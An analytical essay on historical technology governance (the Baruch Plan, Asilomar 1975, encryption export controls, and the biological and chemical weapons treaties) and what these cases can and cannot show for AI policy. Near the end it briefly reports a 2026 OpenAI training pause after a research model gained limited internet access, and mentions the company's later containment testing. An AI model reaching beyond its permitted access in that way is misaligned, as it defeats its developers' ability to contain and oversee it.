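# How Earlier Powerful Technologies Were Governed, and What AI Researchers Have Learned from Them

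## The question, and what a historical case can show about AI

Technology governance covers the laws, treaties, technical standards and informal agreements through which people try to steer who develops a technology, how fast, and for what purpose. Governments, scientists and companies have tried to govern many technologies, including nuclear energy, genetic engineering, chemical and biological weapons, and aircraft, with very mixed results. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to these attempts for guidance, and many proposals for governing AI now rely on interpretations of events such as the 1946 negotiations over international control of nuclear energy or the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

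Michael Aird's *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* (July 2020) lists ten topics he wanted people to study. Aird was then about six months into a research career in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The fourth topic was the history of efforts to regulate technology or otherwise influence its direction, and the fifth was the history of proliferation and nonproliferation (the spread of weapons and attempts to stop it).

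He gave little argument for either topic specifically, and his reasons come from the rest of the post. Under the history of growth and progress, for instance, he hoped to learn how tractable it is to change the speed or direction of a development, and which interventions do it best. He also complained that people in the movement with no training in history had written brief analyses of many such topics, that other people had possibly made big decisions based on them, and that nobody had followed up with anything deeper. He allowed for exceptions, such as work by the research group AI Impacts on sudden jumps in technological progress. Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute suggested that institute's case studies as another exception. These include studies of nuclear power, genetically modified food and biofuels, and Harris worried that they had become so thorough that few people read them.

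The post names almost no cases of technology governance. It refers readers to two works by "Grace", which Aird admits he had not properly read. These are probably Katja Grace's reports on the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to limit the danger of atomic weapons before anyone had built one, and on the Asilomar conference of 1975. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the Szilárd study, wrote in *New report* (2015) that people had been citing Szilárd as a success and that it wanted to check whether the basic story was true.

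A precedent is a past case that someone uses as evidence about what can be done, or what tends to happen, in a present one. A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses, so banning it outright would also lose the benefits. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the people who first planned for atomic energy ruled out a simple ban for this reason and looked for an arrangement that would keep the benefits. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

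### Possibility, mechanism, frequency

People draw different kinds of conclusions from precedents, often in the same paragraph, and evidence that is more than enough to support one kind can offer no support for another.

The easiest conclusion to draw from history is that something is possible, because one case is enough if the account of it is accurate. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily dismantled them, so a state can give up a working arsenal. The case doesn't show how often to expect this, and a single failed attempt would not show that it is impossible.

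A claim about mechanism is stronger, because it holds that one thing caused another and would tend to do so again. To support it, a historian has to trace the intermediate steps and, ideally, find a comparison in which the supposed cause was missing. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, gives a good small example in which each step can be checked. The United States once restricted exports of strong encryption, so engineers wrote standards with an option for weak, "export-grade" encryption. The option outlived the restrictions, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes connected with the practice.

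Estimating how often something happens requires knowing how many times it could have happened. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Vermeer notes that only ten states have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. The comparison with those dozens makes the figure of ten informative. The list of cases must also include them regardless of how they ended, which is harder than it sounds. AI Impacts has begun collecting past efforts that resemble present work on AI risk, including Szilárd's, and aims to assess how close each resemblance is and whether the effort succeeded. So far the collection covers only the resemblance.

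### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

The most common comparison is with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that set out to inform AI governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain. Hatz found them by searching two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web, then checking reference lists. The review sorts the works into four problem areas.

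- **Early development.** These authors study the years around 1945, when scientists could see the bomb coming and governments had no settled policy. They disagree about secrecy. Toby Ord, for instance, notes how thoroughly Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and concludes that an AI developer should not postpone safety work in the hope of a comfortable lead at the end.
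- **International security.** Scholars here mostly reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Some still borrow from deterrence theory. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival powers could hold each other back from a bid for superintelligence through the threat of sabotaging each other's AI infrastructure.
- **International institutions.** The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Most of the authors who discuss it also stress how much harder software is to monitor than uranium.
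- **Domestic safety rules.** This is the newest group and the most optimistic. One of its proposals would make AI developers demonstrate, as nuclear operators must, that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed in advance.

Hatz's central claim is that the analogy is useful to researchers even if AI and nuclear technology are not much alike. Nuclear history provides warnings about what not to do and a well-developed vocabulary for strategic rivalry. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since serious officials once proposed things that would now sound absurd.

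This seems right about vocabulary, though whether "deterrence" describes AI rivalry correctly depends on facts about AI. A single case can also widen the imagination, because it only has to show that something is possible. The warnings are harder to justify. A warning is a claim about a mechanism, and it transfers only if the same mechanism would operate again. The two technologies don't have to be alike overall, but someone has to show that they are alike in that respect. The sample is also limited, because Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use nuclear history once they have decided to use it, but much weaker evidence that they were wise to use it.

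### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and influential people in its government were seriously considering giving them up. That March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer leading its technical consultants, completed the most detailed plan for doing so. The committee assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's supply of fissionable material (used in bombs and reactors), run every dangerous activity, and license the harmless ones. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if the arrangement broke down no single state would end up with all of them. The United States would hand over its bombs in phases.

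President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position at the United Nations, largely because Congress found him acceptable. The committee's plan had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch changed it, calling for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and no Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, without a comparable step by the United States.

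Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for international control of atomic energy on 14 June 1946, saying "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", which Williams (2005) quotes in a retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons, destroy the existing ones within three months and keep the veto. In December ten members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

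Zaidi and Dafoe treat this episode as close to a single observation, since one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise putting less weight on the outcome and more on the many smaller moments within the episode that show officials taking in information, forming beliefs and choosing a strategy.

The case is strong but narrow evidence of what is possible. The only state that had a decisive weapon adopted an official policy of proposing to surrender it to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a spectacularly disruptive technology and to a widespread sense after the war that ordinary politics had failed. But the case does not show that international control could have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine it succeeding only in quite unlikely circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating, or if the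 two powers had been equally armed.

The evidence is better on how control schemes work. Any such scheme has to proceed in stages, and each stage favours one party. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Monitoring raised a related problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have given them a list of targets. Neither problem is specific to uranium, so both could plausibly recur in an agreement about AI data centres.

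Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan's "failure was overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes for it. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb after August 1945, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and relations were deteriorating anyway. *Pravda* did attack the plan's staging, which is some evidence that the staging mattered, but a government that had already decided to refuse would pick the best complaint available. The historical work on the Soviet side is also thin. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson for AI that rivals will not regard a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That may well be true, but the Baruch Plan is weaker support for it than it looks, because a fair plan would probably have failed too.

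A single attempt at international control cannot show how often such attempts fail. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest studying other negotiations, including those for the chemical and biological weapons treaties, but warn that none of these "offer a clean analogy" either.

### The quarrel over nuclear analogies

Nobody in this debate denies that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Private firms lead its development, its methods are widely known, and its supply chain is harder to control without disrupting industry. Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, it gains little from more nuclear weapons, whereas no similar point of diminishing returns is visible for AI.

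*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Her examples come more from government than from scholarship. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks previous writers have neglected the questions of who is in command, how safety compares, and how the Manhattan Project label affects policy.

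In discussing command, Gibbons compares the heads of frontier AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. They too make enormously consequential decisions as individuals when they release a model. But the harm from a release comes later, through people who misuse the model, and the nuclear world has no equivalent of giving the public a powerful capability. Gibbons still finds the analogy helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

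So Gibbons and Hatz are closer than they first appear. Hatz defends uses of nuclear history for which the differences matter little, and Gibbons's point about concentrated power is one of those. Hatz's defence doesn't cover a crash programme on the model of the Manhattan Project, because that copies an institution, and copying requires close resemblance. The argument about imagination even works against Hatz here. If old proposals make bold ideas respectable, the Manhattan Project does this for a race at least as well as the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme does it for international control, and probably better, since the Manhattan Project succeeded.

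One remedy is to name the property that the comparison rests on. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a workshop paper on analogies for generative AI, criticises "gestalt analogies", broad comparisons that convey how big a technology is but hide which of its features matter. It warns that they lead regulators to apply old solutions to a technology that works differently. Such comparisons are hard to avoid. Even in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks because the same was true of nuclear weapons.

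### The technologies nobody built

Even a perfectly understood case happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. Ord (2022) suggests reading the history of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". It can offer hints about dangers and strategies, but events may not take the same course again.

Adding more cases helps only if they are selected fairly, and there is reason to think they aren't, because technologies mostly become famous when somebody builds them. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that this makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember frightening new weapons and failed arms treaties, but weapons that governments considered and dropped get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. When a record survives, later readers tend to assume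 that the weapon could never have worked. Maas's examples include Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb and radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. By his account, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He was also working on a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much further analysis.

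The obvious objection is that many of these technologies were abandoned because they did not work or were unprofitable. The list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were stopped partly by cost, and electric cars. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but batteries of the time could not match a petrol engine, and image seems unlikely to have been the main cause. If engineering and economics explain a case, it has little bearing on whether people can hold back from something dangerous and profitable.

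Maas partly concedes this, accepting that in some cases the people in charge thought the technology unviable or too expensive, and that motives are hard to disentangle. He finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. That is enough to show that restraint is possible, but the 160 candidate cases can't establish how often it happens, because nobody knows how many technologies looked both feasible and attractive in the first place. The informative cases would be those in which people stopped although they believed they could have continued. South Africa is one, since it had already built nuclear weapons. Maas also observes that past restraint came more easily when a technology would take a long time to yield any benefit, had no profitable uses in the meantime, and was controlled by a single institution, conditions that mostly don't hold for AI.

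### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer, writing for the American research organisation RAND in August 2024, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them, and because they differ from one another. This is a sensible way to test popular analogies, but cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate success rates. Some of his classifications are debatable. For instance, he marks genetic engineering as not dual-use, which he can do only because he sets biological weapons aside as a separate subject.

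One of three themes in his cases is that governance depends on sustained consensus about norms, the shared expectations of how people should develop and use a technology. He uses encryption as a warning. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, tried to suppress academic research on codes, which provoked hearings in Congress. From 1979 it instead worked out with academics what kind of security review was legitimate and where it should stop. That understanding weakened over the next two decades as banks, shops and hospitals came to need strong encryption. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of its export restrictions. Because the same country had the consensus and then lost it, this case is better evidence of a mechanism than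 a comparison between unrelated technologies would be. The evidence is still imperfect, because the growth of online commerce both eroded the consensus and raised the cost of the controls, so the controls might have fallen even if discussions had continued.

Another theme is that physical things are much easier to govern than nonphysical ones. Nuclear controls concentrate on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, all of which inspectors can in principle find and count. Encryption is mostly mathematics and software, and determined users obtained it despite export rules. AI has both physical and nonphysical parts. Its most capable models have depended on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run them, but a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance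 might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and tied to hardware that authorities can monitor. He expects such governance to fail if people could make dangerous models on ordinary computers.

His remaining theme is partnership between government and the private sector, and the Internet is the best example. Washington paid for the early research, was an important first customer, and then deliberately handed control to private bodies. In 1995, the National Science Foundation turned its backbone network over to private operators. This policy limited the government's later influence. When it asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical standards, to change them to give officials lawful access to communications, the task force refused. Few people saw the early Internet as a threat to life or national security, whereas people have associated AI with both threats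 from the start. Vermeer would use the Internet's model only for AI that poses minimal risk.

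## Scientists restraining themselves: the Asilomar conference of 1975

Self-governance means that private actors, such as scientists or firms, agree on limits to their own work with little government involvement. The best-known example comes from genetics. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to a moratorium, or temporary halt, on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). In February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could safely resume.

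### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals, to DNA from *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the hybrid into living bacteria next. Robert Pollack, a biologist who had heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and decided not to go ahead, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written to find out what the episode could teach people working on AI risk.

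At a Gordon Research Conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Berg later said the technique had become simple enough for a high-school experiment. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy set up a committee led by Berg.

The committee replied on 26 July 1974 with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to join its members in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The members feared that altered *E. coli* might settle in people's intestines and pass the new genes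 to other bacteria. For other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique together and were among those with the most to gain from continuing, both signed.

### Matching precautions to risk

About 140 scientists attended the 1975 conference, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and filtered or incinerated the exhaust air.

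Besides these physical barriers, the scheme used biological containment, which meant bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and carriers for the new DNA that could grow only in particular hosts. Riskier experiments needed more of both kinds of containment. Copying monkey DNA, which might contain hidden viruses that could infect people, required weakened bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory, while frog DNA could usually be copied in a low-risk one. Some experiments remained off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of a culture able to make something harmful. Most other work could resume, so when Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the conference as recommending an extension of the moratorium, that is true only of this short list of banned experiments.

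The organisers hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it. Sydney Brenner, himself an organiser, asked for one anyway, and the organisers won overwhelmingly. One observer never saw more than five or six hands raised against them. Cohen remembered that only James Watson and Joshua Lederberg joined him in voting against letting the organisers write up the "consensus" afterwards, and he thought other opponents had been afraid to speak. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but had since turned against the whole effort. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes him heckling that "we can't even measure" the risks.

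In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the conference's recommendations and made them a condition of funding. The NIH funded most of the research, so nearly every academic laboratory had to comply. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but followed them too. As the organisers had wanted, the rules started strict and loosened as evidence came in. The NIH revised them nearly thirty times, and in 1995 Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

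David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the techniques in weapons. Berg later explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and preferred to deal with the immediate problem. The recent Biological Weapons Convention also seemed to have dealt with weapons. But Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), said the discussion was "on the means, not the ends".

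### Did the moratorium make anyone safer?

The argument that Asilomar worked, and that AI developers can therefore restrain themselves, depends on several claims. The easiest to defend is that the halt was voluntary and that scientists kept to it. Many of them protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", and Berg used the same words in his own account. The 1974 letter included no way to check compliance, so the claim means that nobody is known to have cheated. The request was also fairly modest, covering two types of experiment for about seven months, with a review meeting already planned. Some people waited longer, and Watson complained that for a couple of years he thought about regulations and not about science.

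It is much harder to show that the restraint reduced any danger. Issues in Science and Technology credits democratic oversight with having "helped to ensure the safety and utility" of recombinant DNA research. But the safety record would also be clean if the research had been safe all along, and Grace concludes that the dangers were probably close to non-existent. Genes move between organisms in nature all the time, which nobody knew in 1975. The pause could still have been reasonable, since a small chance of a catastrophe can justify one, but the record since 1975 provides almost no evidence about whether the precautions would have worked if the research had been dangerous.

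Grace therefore asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. Better laboratory practice would surely have helped a bit. Biochemists new to the field had been sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the drain, and the guidelines forced them to learn better habits. But the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. The value of these precautions would have depended on how dangerous the organism was. Suppose something escapes once a month and precautions halve the rate. If it causes stomach aches, the precautions halve the problem, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

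Grace also considers what might have happened if the evidence had looked worse at the time. The scientists could have moved many experiments to a stricter category. It is much less clear that they would have shut down a large part of their own field on a shared hunch about moderate risk. Several of them noticed that people tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack, whose objection had started it all, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake. This seems to me the most useful observation in the episode, because this bias is not specific to DNA research.

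### Keeping the regulators out

Many of the participants openly wanted to keep control of their field. "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation," Singer wrote in 1976, arguing that laws would be inflexible. Fear of lawsuits also encouraged restraint. On the last evening of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. Berg thought the session changed the outcome dramatically.

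This self-interest doesn't make the rules bad. Scientists could quickly loosen rules they had written themselves as fears faded, while a statute might not have loosened as fast. But self-interest affected who took part. Experts in public health and the environment were mostly absent, and the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. Cobb adds that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If the news had come out, the whole effort would have looked like a way to get rich.

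In what critics call the "Asilomar model", experts identify the risks, define them as technical and then write the rules. Blue and Hogan argue in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) that this leaves the public and regulators to react to decisions that a technology's developers have already made. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the model protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but creates distrust later.

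In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, called a public hearing on the research. A review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it failed to agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Outsiders had imposed stricter rules without driving the research away, though one city, especially one with two such universities, isn't enough to show that public review helps an industry.

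At a meeting in 2000, some of the original organisers joined philosophers, lawyers and officials in concluding that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had grown too strong. Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists had to act early, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

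About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported that civil society groups had already published a statement disputing the meeting's right to make policy. The participants reached no joint verdict on the 1975 model and didn't try to repeat it. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, they produced 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of one of the themes, points out that the 1975 approach equated containment with safety, which makes little sense for organisms that people intend to release. The same difficulty applies to AI models, since companies build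 most of them for public use.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the scientists' promise about their own conduct in 1975, which the NIH could turn into a rule, with the entreaties of 2025, whose signatories asked other people to act without promising anything themselves. The distinction is a good one, though it relies heavily on how the statements were worded. The NIH could have adopted sensible rules whoever had written them, and the rules were followed because of its funding.

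### Loke's six cases

A single conference can't show which conditions make self-governance likely. Loke (2021), in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for more examples during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Loke collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them high, moderate or low on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it involved a technology. The harm criterion counted half as much as each of the others. Seven leads scored well enough to pursue, but Loke dropped one, about an early aviation law, for lack of information.

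The remaining six were the attempt by Leó Szilárd and other physicists to keep nuclear research secret in 1939–40, Asilomar, and later efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, companies that make DNA to order, and nanotechnology researchers. Loke judged Szilárd's campaign and Asilomar the most successful.

In spring 1939, Szilárd asked physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, but they refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. He then suggested that they submit papers as usual, so that journals could record who had been first, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to suppress a measurement on carbon, and eventually the National Academy of Sciences organised a system for withholding papers with the journals' help. But even this, one of the two best cases, partly backfired. Issues in Science and Technology describes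 how the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from an American journal, concluded that a bomb was a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

Loke identifies five factors in these cases that seem to make self-governance more likely: people can see the risk, the government looks likely to step in if they do nothing, the field is small, gatekeepers such as journals or large customers support the effort, and well-known scientists support it too. Loke acknowledges that these findings are tentative. The scores are subjective, several of the cases come from biotechnology, and Loke, who is not a historian, is wary of assuming that one event caused another. With five factors and only six cases, the patterns could also easily be coincidence, and Szilárd succeeded without any threat of regulation. The list is still useful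 as a set of questions to ask about AI.

By late 2026 the people building AI could see its risks. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted whether their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Prominent scientists are worried too, but they are not in the same position as Berg and Boyer, who could halt the experiments that worried them because they ran the laboratories. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit.

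The threat of regulation is weaker than it was in 1975, at least in the United States. President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). AI research as a whole is an enormous field, but Loke suggests that the relevant group may be the organisations trying to build the most general systems. Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, but they compete fiercely and some are in China.

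The biggest difference is in who can act as a gatekeeper. A biologist in 1976 needed NIH money and wanted to publish in journals, whereas an AI company can raise money from investors and release a model without asking any editor. Suppliers of chips and computing power might play a similar role, but they earn more when their customers train more. Berg's warning about corporate science applies here, although Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. But scientists had agreed on those guidelines before the biotechnology industry grew up around them, while the AI industry developed before its field had agreed on rules.

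### Principles, a letter and a pause

AI researchers have borrowed directly from Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at the same site and published 23 voluntary principles for AI, which thousands of people have signed. One is that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". Blue and Hogan, who are hostile to the institute and its priorities, complain with some justification that many of the principles are vague. The 1975 statement specified which laboratory a biologist should use for which DNA, whereas a company could sign the 2017 principles without changing any of its planned experiments.

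The institute's open letter of March 2023 was far more specific. It called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. The 1974 letter had eleven signatories, but some of them were giving up experiments they were ready to do. Most of those who signed in 2023 had no frontier model to stop training, so their letter was a request rather than a promise, in the terms that Making Science Public uses for the two Asilomar meetings.

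OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. The pause is evidence that a company under commercial pressure can halt valuable work when something goes wrong.

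But a halt by one firm is very different from a moratorium across a field, in which no laboratory loses ground because all of them stop. OpenAI's competitors were free to keep training, so it would have lost ground with each extra day and had good reason to keep the pause short. OpenAI also decided for itself when the problem was fixed, while the biologists of 1975 had to defend their plans to their peers with reporters in the room. OpenAI's halt more closely resembles Berg's decision in 1972 to abandon his own experiment. That decision led to a moratorium about two years later, but only after other scientists had agreed to give up experiments of their own.

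## Treaties that ban weapons: biological and chemical

The biologists at Asilomar left weapons off their agenda partly because governments had recently signed a treaty against biological ones. Scientists who agree to a moratorium usually know one another and publish their results, but states that give up a weapon are often enemies with reason to suspect each other of keeping some. They therefore care about verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons are useful to compare because they ban similar things, but only the chemical one has inspectors.

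The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons both build on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which followed the gas attacks of the First World War. The protocol banned the use of these weapons in war, but countries could still develop and stockpile them. Many members reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons, so in practice they promised only not to use them first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

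### A treaty without inspectors

During the Cold War the US Army kept stocks of the agents that cause anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases. Few outsiders knew much about this until 1968, when some 3,000 sheep died near a nerve-agent test in Utah, and journalists and Congress started asking questions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons. President Nixon's science advisers replied that germs were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to take effect, and therefore of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The United States kept its chemical weapons, as nearly all his advisers wanted.

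The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Whether it bans a germ or toxin depends on the purpose for which it is held. Members may not hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so an anthrax culture that is legal in a vaccine laboratory would be illegal in a weapons plant. This wording also covers organisms discovered or made since 1972, but it makes violations hard to prove, because anyone who finds anthrax must still establish its purpose.

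The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the job of checking whether members comply. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since 1987 members have been expected to submit annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but these are self-reports.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The programme produced enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.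 The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Government experts began studying possible verification measures in 1991, and negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have added some to the treaty. The United States rejected it in 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the draft would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts" at facilities it did not have to declare. The United States also worried that inspectors' visits would expose companies' trade secrets.

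### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it defines weapons by their purpose, so almost any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody intends to use it as one. But it adds a system for checking compliance, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs.

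Verification starts with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents with almost no civilian use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, a former war gas that is now a raw material for plastics. Members must declare which of their factories handle these chemicals and in what amounts. OPCW inspectors then make routine visits to check the declarations.

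The treaty provides for challenge inspections of places that a government has not declared. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory. Inspectors can arrive on as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. By 2025 no member had requested one.

The destruction of declared weapons is the treaty's clearest achievement. Members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while inspectors watched. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017. The United States, which had most of the rest, finished in July 2023.

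Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces kept using chemical weapons, often chlorine, which is on none of the convention's schedules because water treatment and much of industry depend on it. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but it can't impose punishments itself, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 suspect sites, several times as many as Assad had declared.

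Russia's compliance is also in doubt. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reported that Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026. Britain linked them to the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England in 2018 and to a poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. If Britain is right, Russia kept a small chemical weapons programme while inspectors were certifying that its large one had ended.

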